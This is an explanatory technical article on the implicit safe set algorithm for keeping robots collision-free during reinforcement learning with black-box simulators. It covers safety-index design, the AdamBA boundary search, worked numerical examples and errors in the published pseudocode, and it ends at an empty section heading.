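# The implicit safe set algorithm for reinforcement learning with black-box simulators

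## The problem of keeping every step safe without equations for the dynamics

The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) is a method for preventing collisions while a robot learns a task by trial and error. Each time the learning program proposes an action, ISSA runs a simulator to predict where it would take the robot. If the result is dangerous, ISSA sends the motors a nearby safe action instead. Zhao, He and Liu, of Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method in 2021 in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods also replaced unsafe actions, but they relied on equations of motion, whereas ISSA needs only a program that predicts the next state.

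### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from experience to control something, here a robot. At each time step t, it observes the state xₜ, which for a mobile robot might hold position and velocity, and picks an action uₜ, such as a forward force and a turning rate. It then receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent only discovers which actions are good by trying many bad ones, which is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous in a car.

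The common way to add safety is to assign each step a cost as well as a reward, and to set a limit d on the expected total cost over an episode (one run of the task). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing safety constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and count this among the most popular. It is popular largely because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and maximize the difference. But a limit on the average allows bad episodes as long as good ones balance them. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 1, a policy that has no collisions in nine out of ten episodes and ten collisions in the other still satisfies the constraint.

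ISSA aims to meet a stricter condition, in which the cost must stay under its limit at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass. The robot may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and dropping one glass violates the condition even if the robot put earlier ones down safely.

Limiting the expected total cost to zero does not ensure safety during training. Costs are never negative, so the limit would rule out every violation if it held from the start, but algorithms that work with expected cost learn what is unsafe largely by doing it. Two of them still violated the constraints in the 2021 experiments with the limit set to zero. The survey by Zhao and colleagues therefore separates methods that are safe once training has converged from methods that are safe throughout training, where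 every intermediate policy has to comply. ISSA is of the latter kind. In exchange for this safety, such methods generally explore less of the state space, and many of them require extensive prior knowledge about the environment.

To keep every step safe, ISSA leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and adds a safeguard that checks the action the policy proposes (the reference action) and replaces it if it is unsafe. The safeguard acts before the robot moves, so even an untrained policy can run with it in place. According to Oh and Nguyen (2026), the common understanding in the field is that hard constraints during training interfere with learning and lower the agent's final performance. This concern is a reason for the safeguard to change the policy's actions as little as possible.

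### Why a distance limit is not enough

Write the robot's motion as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ),

where f returns the next state for a given state and action. The authors assume that f is deterministic, and also that it is a black box, meaning that one can evaluate it but cannot inspect its equations. One evaluation, for one candidate action, is a query. This is where the word "implicit" in the algorithm's name comes from.

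The user then specifies which states are acceptable by choosing a function φ₀. The states with φ₀(x) ≤ 0 form the safe set. The ISSA papers treat only one case in full, a mobile robot on a flat floor. In that case, the robot and the obstacles are circles and φ₀ is d_min − d, where d is the distance between the centers of the robot and the obstacle, and d_min is at least the sum of their radii. With several obstacles, φ₀ is the largest of these values, so it depends only on the obstacle with the least clearance.

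φ₀ is easy to write down, but it doesn't depend on speed. Suppose two cars on a straight road are each 50 meters from the edge of the forbidden zone and can brake at 6 meters per second squared. The one traveling at 20 meters per second needs about 33 meters to stop, while the one traveling at 30 needs 75 and will enter the zone whatever its driver does. Yet both have φ₀ = −50, so both are in the safe set. A safeguard that checked only φ₀ one step ahead would let the faster car continue until just before the zone, by which point no available action could keep it out.

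The safeguard needs a score that is already high for the faster car. The safety index φ provides this by counting approach speed as well as distance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* describes the index as a nonlinear variant of high-order control barrier functions. The idea predates ISSA. Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, sets three conditions on such an index. It must vary smoothly in time. The robot's input must be able to affect the index's rate of change. Finally, if the robot starts in the safe set and its actions lower the index whenever the index is zero or above, the robot must never reach an unsafe state.

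The general method is to start from φ₀, possibly reshaped, and add multiples of its rates of change until the robot's action directly affects how φ changes. For a robot that controls its acceleration, one rate is enough, because the rate of change of distance is a speed and acceleration changes speed directly. If the weight on approach speed is too small, the index signals danger only when the robot can no longer brake as hard as required, so the weight has to fit the robot's top speed and braking power.

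The algorithm then keeps the system in a smaller set than the one the user specified, namely the states that satisfy both φ₀(x) ≤ 0 and φ(x) ≤ 0. Neither condition implies the other. The fast car satisfies the first but, with a suitable weight on speed, violates the second. A robot that is too close to an obstacle but backing away quickly violates the first and may satisfy the second, because moving away lowers φ.

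For this smaller set the authors want two guarantees:

- Forward invariance: a robot that starts inside the set never leaves it.
- Finite-time convergence: a robot that starts outside the set enters it after finitely many time steps.

Forward invariance applies only to a robot that starts in a safe state. A robot that starts too close to an obstacle, or too fast, needs the second guarantee. No one could prove forward invariance for the whole safe set the user declared, because that set includes the fast car.

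### The closest safe action

To turn the index into a rule for choosing actions, Zhao and colleagues define what they call the set of safe control, here the safe action set. It contains every action u that the robot can physically perform and for which

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

The number η is how much the rule requires the index to fall at each step. If η is 0.5 and the index is 3, an action qualifies only if it brings the index to 2.5 or lower, and a robot that always finds such an action reaches zero within six steps. If the index is already at 0.5 or below, the action only has to leave it at or below zero, so a robot far from every obstacle can take almost any action. With η = 0, the value used in the paper when time steps are very short, the rule stops a positive index from rising but doesn't require it to fall. A robot could then remain unsafe indefinitely without breaking the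 rule, so ensuring convergence takes extra work.

Among the qualifying actions the safeguard picks the one nearest to the reference action uʳ:

minimize ‖u − uʳ‖² over all u in the safe action set.

This is the projection problem, and the online half of ISSA is a way of solving it. If the reference action already qualifies, the robot carries it out unchanged. The problem uses distance between actions in place of reward, on the assumption that a small change to the policy's action will usually reduce reward only slightly.

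With known equations of a convenient form, the projection is easy. The convenient form is called control-affine: the state changes at the rate ẋ = p(x) + G(x)u, so that the action enters linearly, however complicated p and G may be as functions of the state. By the chain rule the index then changes at the rate

φ̇ = ∇φ·p(x) + ∇φ·G(x)u,

where ∇φ is the gradient of the index with respect to the state. At any given moment the state is fixed, and everything here except u is a known number. The demand that φ fall at a rate of at least η becomes a single linear inequality, L·u ≤ b, with L = ∇φ·G(x) and b = −η − ∇φ·p(x). In a space of actions with two components, that inequality puts a straight line across the plane and declares one side of it safe. Such a region is a half-space.

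Minimizing a squared distance subject to linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. When the limits on the action don't affect the solution, one can find it by hand. For example, if L = (2, 1), b = 1 and uʳ = (1, 1), the reference action gives L·uʳ = 3, which exceeds b by 2. The shortest path to the line L·u = 1 is parallel to L, whose squared length is 5, so one subtracts 2/5 of L from uʳ and arrives at (0.2, 0.6). Liu gives this correction in general form, and interprets L as the "safe" direction and the right-hand side as a measure of how much effort safety requires.

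*Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) showed that several older safeguards fit a common scheme of this sort. Two of them solve a closest-action problem but differ in when they intervene. The barrier function method limits how fast the index can rise even while the robot is safe, so it can adjust actions at any time. The safe set algorithm, ISSA's direct ancestor, leaves the reference action alone until the index reaches zero, then corrects it more strongly.

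All of this depends on L and b, which are computed from p and G, and a black-box simulator provides neither p nor G. A query gives the next state for one action, which is enough to compute φ there and check whether that action is safe. It doesn't show where the boundary of the safe action set lies, and without the control-affine assumption that boundary need not be straight. Checking every combination of action values is impractical for all but the simplest robots. With ten values per component, a two-component action takes 100 queries, but the twelve-component action of the four-legged robot in the 2021 experiments takes a trillion, and the robot needs an answer at every time step.

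A safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 learns a linear approximation from data and solves the resulting problem in closed form. In the journal paper, Zhao and colleagues object that most systems are not linear in the required way, and that assuming the safe actions form a half-space hides states in which no safe action exists. Replacing the simulator with a neural network doesn't make the problem easy either. According to *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, finding the action that minimizes an objective under such a network is hard even without a safety constraint.

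ISSA has two stages. Offline, before the robot moves, the designer picks the parameters of φ by a design rule, an inequality meant to ensure that the safe action set always contains an action for the online search to find. Online, the algorithm checks each reference action and, if the action fails the check, searches for the edge of the safe action set with a limited number of queries.

### What "model-free" means here

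The 2021 title calls the method model-free, meaning that nobody has to supply an analytical model, or equations, for the dynamics. The term can mislead because in reinforcement learning it usually describes an agent that learns without any means of predicting the next state. ISSA needs a function that makes this prediction. Zhao and colleagues suggest either a high-fidelity simulator of the robot (a "digital twin") or a neural network that has learned the robot's behavior from data.

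The algorithm also relies on some physical knowledge of the robot. The design rule uses bounds on the robot's speed and acceleration relative to the obstacle, and the proofs assume that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its bounds. The authors consider this easy to satisfy for most wheeled and tracked robots. They are probably right, but it is still an assumption about the dynamics, and the designer has to know that it holds.

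A larger qualification is that the journal paper's theorems assume the robot moves as f predicts. The paper does not analyze how accurate the black-box dynamics are. If the simulator puts the robot ten centimeters from where it really ends up, the theorems apply only to the simulated robot.

### From the safe set algorithm to the journal paper

Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published the safe set algorithm in 2014 for robots that work beside people. In the version in Liu's 2017 thesis, the robot predicts how a nearby person will move, adds a margin for prediction errors, and projects its planned action onto a half-space. One demonstration uses a simulated two-link arm that backs away from an approaching human. This version assumes that the robot's equations are known and control-affine. The 2014 existence result also assumes that the robot's input has no upper limit, so a strong enough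 push is always available. ISSA had to work with a black-box simulator and with limited inputs, such as the force of real brakes.

Zhao and colleagues presented the 2021 paper at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in London that November. It contains the design rule, the search procedure and a theorem on forward invariance. It also reports zero safety violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a modest reduction in reward. The abstract on the proceedings website also mentions finite-time convergence, but the theorem in the paper covers only forward invariance and assumes that the time between actions is close to zero.

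The later work's main change is to remove that last assumption. A real controller issues actions at fixed intervals and cannot react between them. Zhao, Li and Liu (2024) posted the longer version as a preprint in May 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) published it under the same title in December 2025, with Tairan He as a fourth author. It adds a design rule for time steps of noticeable length. It also adds a rule called the convergence trigger (CTrigger) and uses it to prove finite-time convergence as well as forward invariance.

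## Choosing a safety index from speed and braking limits

Zhao and colleagues define the safety index φ with a fixed formula that has a few adjustable parameters. Their rule for choosing these parameters uses the robot's top speed and braking limit, but not its equations of motion.

### The formula and the rule

Each obstacle i has its own index,

φᵢ = σ + d_minⁿ − dᵢⁿ − k·ḋᵢ,

and φ is the largest of these. Here dᵢ is the distance between the centers of the robot and the obstacle, and ḋᵢ is the rate at which that distance changes. It is negative when the robot is getting closer, so the last term raises the index during an approach and lowers it during a retreat. The parameters σ, n and k are positive and the same for every obstacle. With n = 1 and both σ and k at zero, the index would reduce to φ₀, the plain distance test.

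The design rule sets η = 0 and requires

n·(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max,

where v_max is the highest speed the robot can have relative to an obstacle and a_min is its hardest braking, written as a negative acceleration. If the rule holds, then according to the paper's Proposition 1 the safe action set contains at least one action in every state. The proposition assumes that:

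- the speed v relative to the obstacle stays between 0 and v_max, and the acceleration a and turning rate w have fixed limits, with zero inside both ranges;
- for every pair of a and w within those limits, some action produces that pair;
- at most one obstacle at a time is critical, meaning that φᵢ ≥ 0;
- the time between actions is close to zero (longer time steps need a different rule).

### Where the rule comes from

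Take a single obstacle and a state in which φ ≥ 0. With η = 0 and very short time steps, an action is safe if it keeps the index from rising, that is, if φ̇ ≤ 0. Differentiating the formula gives

φ̇ = −n·dⁿ⁻¹·ḋ − k·d̈.

Now let α be the angle between the robot's heading and the line from the robot to the obstacle. Only the part of the velocity that points along this line changes the distance, so ḋ = −v·cos α. Differentiating once more gives d̈ = −a·cos α + v·w·sin α, where w is the rate at which α changes. After substitution, the condition φ̇ ≤ 0 becomes

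−a·cos α + v·w·sin α ≥ n·dⁿ⁻¹·v·cos α / k.

The robot controls the left side through a and w. The current state fixes the right side. Zhao and colleagues check three cases:

- The robot is standing still (v = 0). Choosing a = 0 makes both sides zero.
- The robot is moving away from the obstacle or past it (cos α ≤ 0). With a = w = 0 the left side is zero, and the right side is zero or negative.
- The robot is approaching (cos α > 0). Dividing by v·cos α leaves −a/v + w·tan α ≥ n·dⁿ⁻¹/k.

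The robot only has to act when it is approaching the obstacle. Its best response is then to brake as hard as it can and turn away, which makes w·tan α positive. When the robot is heading straight at the obstacle, tan α is zero, so turning has no immediate effect on the approach speed. Braking also removes a smaller share of the speed when the robot is moving fast. The left side is therefore smallest at α = 0 and v = v_max, where it equals −a_min/v_max.

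The right side grows with distance if n is above 1, so the hardest case is the greatest distance at which the index is still zero or more. Setting φ ≥ 0 in the formula gives

dⁿ ≤ σ + d_minⁿ + k·v·cos α,

and this bound, too, is largest when the robot is heading straight at the obstacle at top speed. The same state is the worst for both sides, so one inequality covers all the others. Inserting the largest d gives the design rule.

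The papers' definition of the set of states to check has a minus sign before k·v·cos α. The formula for φ requires a plus, and the later lines of the proof use one, so the error does not affect the result. The last step needs n ≥ 1, but the papers require only that n be positive. For n below 1, dⁿ⁻¹ is largest close to the obstacle, so the rule would use the wrong distance.

The rest of the proof covers two cases. If φ is negative, every action is safe, because the index changes at a limited rate and cannot reach zero within a vanishingly short step. If there are several obstacles, the proof assumes that at most one is critical. Any action is acceptable for the others, so the safe actions for the whole scene are the ones that are safe for the critical obstacle.

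### A worked example

As an example, a small wheeled robot has a top speed of 1 m/s and can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². Its center must stay at least 0.15 m from the center of any obstacle, and its designer sets σ to 0.04.

With n = 1, the exponent in the rule is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the rule reduces to 1/k ≤ 2, or k ≥ 0.5. In general, the smallest k for n = 1 is v_max/(−a_min), the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. With n = 2, the rule becomes √(0.0625 + k) ≤ k, so k must be at least about 1.06.

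At n = 1 and k = 0.5, the index is 0.19 − d plus half the approach speed. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle at top speed, the index reaches zero at d = 0.69 m, and the speed term accounts for 0.5 m of that distance. Under full braking, the robot can stop in v²/(2·2) = 0.25 m. The speed term is therefore twice the braking distance, a comparison that the papers do not make but that follows directly from their formulas.

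The index grows in proportion to the speed v, while braking distance grows with the square of v. To hold the index at zero during a head-on approach, the robot has to brake at a rate of v/k, which is the full 2 m/s² at top speed but only 1 m/s² at half speed. The robot therefore brakes more and more gently as it slows, whereas the quickest approach would use full braking until it stopped.

The extra distance helps if the brakes are weaker than the designer thought. If a wet floor halves the maximum deceleration to 1 m/s², k = 0.5 no longer satisfies the rule, and the index rises above zero even under full braking. But a robot that starts braking fully 0.69 m from the obstacle still stops 0.19 m from it, outside the forbidden distance.

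### What k and n do

The parameter k weights approach speed, and Zhao and colleagues compare its effect to that of a limit on time to collision. For any n of at least 1, a large enough k satisfies the rule, because the left side shrinks toward zero as k grows.

The exponent n sets how the index weighs distance. The authors let the designer choose n freely, and k then follows from the rule. They describe a larger n as strict when the robot is close to an obstacle and permissive when it is far away, and illustrate this by plotting the index for n = 1 and n = 4 with k at 0.5 in both plots. But a designer cannot keep k at 0.5 while raising n, because n = 4 requires a k of about 16 for the example robot. The table shows how far from an obstacle the index reaches zero when the robot is heading straight at it and k has the smallest value the rule permits.

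| n | Smallest k | Standing still | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 m | 0.44 m | 0.69 m |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.25 m | 0.77 m | 1.06 m |
| 4 | 16.1 | 0.45 m | 1.69 m | 2.01 m |

Raising n makes this robot more cautious at every speed in the table. Part of the difference comes from units, since σ is added to dⁿ and 0.04 represents a different length in each row. Most of it comes from k, because when σ and d_min are small compared with the other terms, the smallest permitted k makes the index reserve about 2n times the braking distance at top speed. The long-range permissiveness that the paper describes is of little use to a robot that cannot exceed 1 m/s, so n = 1 is the better choice here. The benchmark runs also use n = 1.

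### Testing the index in simulation

Zhao and colleagues examined how the choice of index affects the set of safe actions. They picked a random unsafe state of a simulated robot with two controls, one for driving and one for turning, and computed how much each combination of driving and turning commands would change the index in one step. They plotted the results as heat maps, with red for actions that raise the index and blue for actions that lower it.

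With an index that counts only distance, σ + d_min − d, the whole map was red, meaning no action was safe. This happened because the index's rate of change, v·cos α, depends on the robot's current motion, not on its next action. If the example robot approaches at 0.5 m/s with 0.01 s time steps, it moves 5 mm closer in one step without braking and 4.9 mm closer with full braking. The index rises either way, so it fails Liu's condition that the robot's input must be able to affect the index's rate of change.

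The next maps add approach speed to the index, with n = 2, and the blue area grows as k increases (from 0.25 to 5 in the journal version). This agrees with the formula for φ̇, in which k multiplies the only term that the robot can influence. Because the maps show a single state, they illustrate how the index works but cannot confirm that a safe action exists everywhere, a claim that depends on the proof.

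In a second experiment, the robot learned to reach a goal among four hazards under several values of k. Its average return (the total reward per episode) fell as k rose past what was needed. The heat maps don't show this drawback, so on their own they might suggest making k as large as possible.

 The authors attribute the drop to a more conservative robot.

The two results are compatible because a larger k makes more actions safe in a state that is already dangerous, but also makes more states count as dangerous. With n = 1 and k = 2, the example robot at top speed would have to start slowing down 2.19 m from an obstacle, and in a small room the safeguard would be correcting it most of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one for which every state has a safe action, and that the design rule gives this value. This is right under the proposition's assumptions,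 because with any smaller k, a robot driving straight at an obstacle at top speed would reach a state where the index rises even under full braking.

### Which robots and scenes break the assumptions

The proposition's assumptions are reasonable for a slow indoor robot among a few fixed obstacles. Other settings cause trouble.

The speed limit v_max is relative to the obstacle, so it includes the obstacle's speed. If the example robot shares a path with cyclists who ride at 5 m/s, the relative speed can reach 6 m/s, and the rule for n = 1 requires k ≥ 3. Since all obstacles share the same k, the robot now has to start slowing down 3.19 m from a lamppost.

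Acceleration limits can also vary with the robot's state. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (Chen, Zhao and Liu, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot modeled as a simple wheeled one, which can accelerate forward from a standstill but not at top speed. If braking also varies with speed, the designer can still use the rule by setting a_min to the weakest full braking at any speed, which makes k larger. Zhao and colleagues measured the limits in a simulator by applying extreme inputs and recording the resulting accelerations. The strongest braking in such a record would be the wrong value for a_min, because the rule needs braking that is available in every state.

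In the journal paper's simulations, a low-level controller reaches any requested combination of acceleration and turning rate within six milliseconds. A car cannot produce every combination, because it cannot turn on the spot and hard braking uses up grip that its tires need for steering. These limits matter little for fixed obstacles, since braking in a straight line is enough to keep the index from rising.

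Moving obstacles are a more serious problem. Suppose the example robot is parked facing north and a person walks toward it from the east at 1 m/s. With n = 1 and k = 0.5, the index reaches zero when the person is 0.69 m away. The robot can accelerate only north or south, and neither that nor turning on the spot changes the approach speed at that moment. The index rises whatever the robot does, so the safe action set is empty. The proof doesn't cover this case because α is measured from the robot's heading, and ḋ = −v·cos α then holds only if the relative motion is along that heading. The papers' problem statement allows moving obstacles, but the hazards and pillars in their benchmark are stationary.

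Even fixed obstacles can violate the assumption that only one is critical at a time. Suppose the example robot drives at top speed toward the midpoint between two pillars whose centers are 0.6 m apart. When it is 0.4 m short of the midpoint, each pillar is 0.5 m away and the robot is approaching each at 0.8 m/s. The safety index for each pillar is 0.19 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.09, so both are critical. A wall causes the same problem if only circles are available and it has to be represented as a row of them.

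A safe action still exists in this example. With n = 1 and fixed obstacles, a robot that brakes in a straight line at a rate of v/k keeps every index from rising, however many obstacles there are. The papers do not prove this, but it follows from the formula for φ̇. It no longer holds when obstacles move. If two people walk toward a stationary robot from the front and from behind, each at 0.5 m/s, the sum of their two indices rises whatever the robot does. Once both people are 0.44 m away, both indices are at zero and no action can keep both from rising above it. The journal paper leaves densely cluttered environments, where several constraints may be active at once, to future work.

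The rule applies only to motion in a plane, so it does not cover a drone that can climb over an obstacle or a robot arm whose elbow may hit something while its hand is clear. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) describes such worst-case analysis as limited to simple two-dimensional robots and proposes a more general method. The method looks for parameters together with an algebraic proof that, in every state on the boundary φ = 0, at least one available action lowers the index. The proof works by writing a certain polynomial as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. The paper tests the method on ground vehicles and on robot arms with different numbers of joints.

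Because this guarantee covers only the boundary, it does not help a robot that starts in an unsafe state. Chen and colleagues extend the method to all states with φ ≥ 0 and to limits that vary with the state, and they prove forward invariance and finite-time convergence. The extended method needs much more computation for complex robots, since the number of cases to check can double with each additional control input. Both methods also require control-affine equations of motion, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

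## Searching for a safe action by querying the simulator

The design rule is meant to ensure that a safe action exists, and the online half of ISSA has to find one by querying the simulator.

### What a query involves

The safeguard first computes the limit on the next value of the index, max{φ(x) − η, 0}, from the current state, without querying the simulator. It then uses each query to classify one action as safe or unsafe.

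In the Safety Gym experiments, the black box is MuJoCo, the physics simulator that runs the benchmark. To query it, Zhao and colleagues save the simulator's state, apply a candidate action u for one time step, compute φ from the new positions and velocities, and load the saved state. The saved state must include everything that affects the next step, including velocities, the position of any box the robot is pushing, and the memory of any low-level motor controller. If something is missing, each query changes the starting point of the next one.

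The method first queries the simulator with the reference action and starts the search only if that action is unsafe. The printed algorithm begins after this check has found the action unsafe, so the check belongs in the code that calls the algorithm.

### Why the search looks for an edge

If the reference action is unsafe, the closest safe action lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. A safe action off the boundary is surrounded by other safe actions, so moving it slightly toward the reference action gives a safe action that is closer. This argument works for a safe action set of any shape. It also works for an action at the limit of what the motors can do, as long as the reference action is within the limits too.

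The search can therefore ignore the interior of the safe action set and look only for points on its boundary, where the label changes between safe and unsafe. Finding such a point on a straight line between an unsafe action and a safe one takes few queries.

### Phase 1: stepping outward and bisecting

The search procedure, AdamBA (Adaptive Momentum Boundary Approximation), adapts a line search that Armijo published in 1966 for minimizing a function. "Momentum" refers to the way AdamBA's steps grow. It searches in random directions and computes no gradient, although the papers call these directions "unit gradient vectors".

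The designer chooses the number of directions m, the first step length β and the tolerance ε. Phase 1 then works as follows:

1. Draw m random vectors from a Gaussian distribution and scale each to length 1. If the distribution has the same spread in every component, all directions are equally likely.
2. For each direction, start at the reference action and take a step of length β. If the new action is within the motors' limits, query it. If it is unsafe, double the step length and step again from there.
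3. If a step leaves the limits, discard the direction.
4. If a step reaches a safe action, stop stepping. The edge lies somewhere between this action and the previous one.
5. Bisect: query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the two ends are less than ε apart. Store the safe end as a candidate.
6. When all the directions are done, return the candidate closest to the reference action. If there are no candidates, go to phase 2.

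Keeping the safe end matters because the unsafe end, though slightly closer to the reference action, would break the rule.

As an example, take a robot with a single control that ranges from −10 to 10. The reference action is 8, and actions are safe if they are at most 2.3, which the safeguard has no way of knowing in advance. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the downward search goes like this:

| Query | Action | Label | Edge lies between |
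|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | unsafe | |
| 2 | 5 | unsafe | |
| 3 | 1 | safe | 1 and 5 |
| 4 | 3 | unsafe | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 | safe | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | unsafe | 2 and 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.25 | safe | 2.25 and 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.375 | unsafe | 2.25 and 2.375 |
| 9 | 2.3125 | unsafe | 2.25 and 2.3125 |

The search returns 2.25 after nine queries, not counting the one that checked the reference action. The best possible answer is 2.3. An upward search would query the simulator at 9, step to 11, and stop because 11 is out of range.

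### Three traps in the printed listing

Someone who copies the pseudocode line by line will run into trouble in three places.

The step length matters most. In Zhao and colleagues' listing, β doubles inside the loop and is not reset before the next direction. After the downward search in the example, β is 4, so the next direction would start with a step of 4. Because the step never shrinks, later directions are increasingly likely to leave the limits on the first step. The journal paper discusses the choice of an "initial" β, so Zhao and colleagues probably meant to reset β for each direction.

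The second trap is the handling of actions outside the limits. According to the paper's text, AdamBA discards search directions that leave the limits, but in the listing an out-of-range step only ends the loop, and the out-of-range action stays in the returned set. If the listing is followed literally, phase 1 could choose an action that the motors cannot perform and that was never checked in the simulator. Phase 2 would also never run, because the set of candidates would never be empty.

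The names of the two ends of the bracket are misleading, because the S in P_S stands for the label of the starting action, not for "safe". In phase 1 the starting action is unsafe, so P_S is the unsafe end and P_NS is the safe one.

### How doubling steps can miss a safe action

Doubling the step lets the search cross a large unsafe region in a few queries, but the gaps between queries grow with distance. The search tests points at distances β, 3β, 7β, 15β and so on from the reference action. If the only safe actions in the example were between 2 and 3, the downward search would test 7, 5, 1 and −7, find them all unsafe, and leave the range on its next step.

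A smaller β does not reliably help, because each query is still slightly more than twice as far out as the last. If a safe stretch begins at distance r along a search line, the search is sure to hit it only if the stretch is at least r + β long. Here r is 5 and β is 1, so the stretch would have to be at least 6 long, but it is only 1.

When every action beyond a single edge is safe, as when the limit was 2.3, doubling usually works well, but it can fail if that edge is close to the motors' limits. With the smallest k that the design rule permits, a robot driving straight at an obstacle at top speed may have only one safe option, full braking. If full braking is −10 in the example, the search tests −7, steps to −23 and discards the direction without testing −10. A programmer can fix this by testing the point where the search line meets the limits before discarding the direction, which adds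 at most one query per direction. The papers do not include this step and leave such cases to phase 2.

Skipping a range of safe actions does more harm when there is another one farther out. If actions of −5 and below were safe as well as those between 2 and 3, the query at −7 would succeed and the bisection would return −5. This is 13 away from the reference action, while 3 is 5 away. Phase 2 would not correct the mistake, because phase 1 would have found a candidate.

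### Phase 2: finding an anchor on a grid

Phase 2 runs when every direction has failed. The safeguard tests the points of a coarse grid over the whole range of actions, then a finer one, and so on until it finds a safe action, which the papers call the anchor. The anchor can be anywhere in that range, so the safeguard next looks for an edge between it and the reference action.

The safeguard runs AdamBA once more from the reference action, searching only toward the anchor. The first step is a quarter of the distance between the two. Because steps double, the search tests the points one quarter and three quarters of the way along, then jumps past the anchor. If this search fails, the safeguard runs another from the anchor back toward the reference action, with the same first step size. That step lands on the three-quarter point, which is already known to be unsafe, so the label changes immediately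 and bisection finds an edge.

In the example where only actions between 2 and 3 are safe, a grid that starts with −10, 0 and 10 and halves its spacing each time finds its first safe point, the anchor, at 2.5. The reference action, 8, is 5.5 away from the anchor, so the search from 8 tests 6.625, 3.875 and −1.625, then leaves the range without finding a safe action. The search from the anchor tests 3.875, finds it unsafe, and bisects four times to return about 2.93.

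A simpler method is to bisect directly between the anchor and the reference action. The anchor is safe and the reference action is unsafe, so an edge of the safe set lies between them. In the example, this gives the same 2.93 with six queries instead of eight. Direct bisection also always returns an action at least as close to the reference action as the anchor is, which the published version does not guarantee. If the actions between −2 and −1 were safe too, the published version's step past the anchor would land on −1.625, and the search would return an action near −1, farther from the reference action than the anchor is.

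Phase 2 is only a fallback. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may be too slow for real-time use and that the delay could make the robot's movements jerky. This phase mostly determines how long the search takes and whether it always ends.

### Safe, but not the closest

With one control, AdamBA returns an action that is locally optimal to within the tolerance, because moving it any closer to the reference action would make it unsafe. This is generally not true with two or more controls, because the action may also get closer to the reference action by moving along the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

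In the earlier case, the reference action is (1, 1) and an action is safe if 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The closest safe action is (0.2, 0.6), at a distance of 0.89. Suppose the random directions are left, right, up and down. Searching left finds the edge of the safe set at (0, 1), which is 1 away, and searching down finds it at (1, −1), which is 2 away. The other two directions never reach it. Ignoring the small error from the tolerance, phase 1 returns (0, 1). But (0.1, 0.8) is also on the edge and only 0.92 away, so (0, 1) is not even a local optimum.

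In 2021, Zhao and colleagues stated that the algorithm finds a "local optimal solution" of the projection problem. The corresponding proposition in the journal paper accurately describes the solution as "sub-optimal", meaning a safe action on the boundary, although a supporting lemma keeps the older wording. The difference can affect reward but not safety, because any safe action keeps the index within its limit.

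The papers also state that the search finds the globally closest safe action as m goes to infinity. This is true when the closest part of the safe action set is wide enough for the doubling steps to land in it. Otherwise the search can miss that part, because adding directions closes the gaps between search lines but not the gaps between queries along each line. With a single control there are only two directions, and repeating them would never find the stretch between 2 and 3 that doubling skipped in the earlier example.

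### Choosing the step length, tolerance and number of directions

Zhao and colleagues recommend setting β to 5–10% of the "state-space scale", the growth factor to 2, and ε to match the resolution of the robot's actuators. They report that these settings required the fewest queries in practice. Since β is a distance between actions, the relevant scale is presumably the range of the actions. In Safety Gym each control runs from −10 to 10, so β would be between 1 and 2.

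They warn that a small β wastes queries stepping outward and that a large one overshoots and needs many corrections. The one-control example supports the first warning more than the second. With β = 0.01, the search for the edge at 2.3 takes 16 queries instead of nine. With β = 10 it takes eight, because one big step replaces three smaller ones and adds only one bisection. The greater danger of a large β is that the first step leaves the limits and the search loses that direction altogether, as happens in the example with β = 20.

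The tolerance ε is easier to set. Halving it adds only about one query for each direction that finds an edge, but a tolerance finer than the motors can reproduce has no benefit. The paper also suggests drawing new directions periodically. Its listing already does so on every call, so the advice matters mainly to a programmer who stores a fixed set of directions to save time.

The number of directions has the largest effect on the quality of the result. If the edge is straight and far from the motors' limits, a direction at an angle θ to the ideal one reaches the edge at 1/cos θ times the shortest distance. For a robot with two controls, the best of three random directions gives a median correction about 25% longer than necessary. This excess falls to about 9% with five directions and 2% with ten.

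The results in Safety Gym follow the same pattern. On a task with four hazards, the two-control robot earned 74% as much reward with three directions as with ten, and 83% as much with five. Using more than ten directions brought no further improvement.

For the four-legged robot with twelve controls, the researchers used 20 directions. Phase 1 found at least one safe action in 98% of searches. They count this as success, while noting that the action may be far from the reference action. It probably is far, because most random directions in twelve dimensions are nearly at right angles to the ideal one. By the same calculation, the best of 20 typically gives a correction almost twice as long as necessary. Adding directions helps slowly, because only about one random direction in 15,000 comes within 30 degrees of the ideal.

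The search lines are independent, so a computer with several copies of the simulator can search them in parallel. The instructions for the 2021 code, which TairanHe published as *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, list options for the index parameters and for the number of processors used in "parallel sampling", but not for β, ε or m. Anyone who wants to tune the search therefore has to look in the source code.

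## Whether the search always ends, and how long it takes

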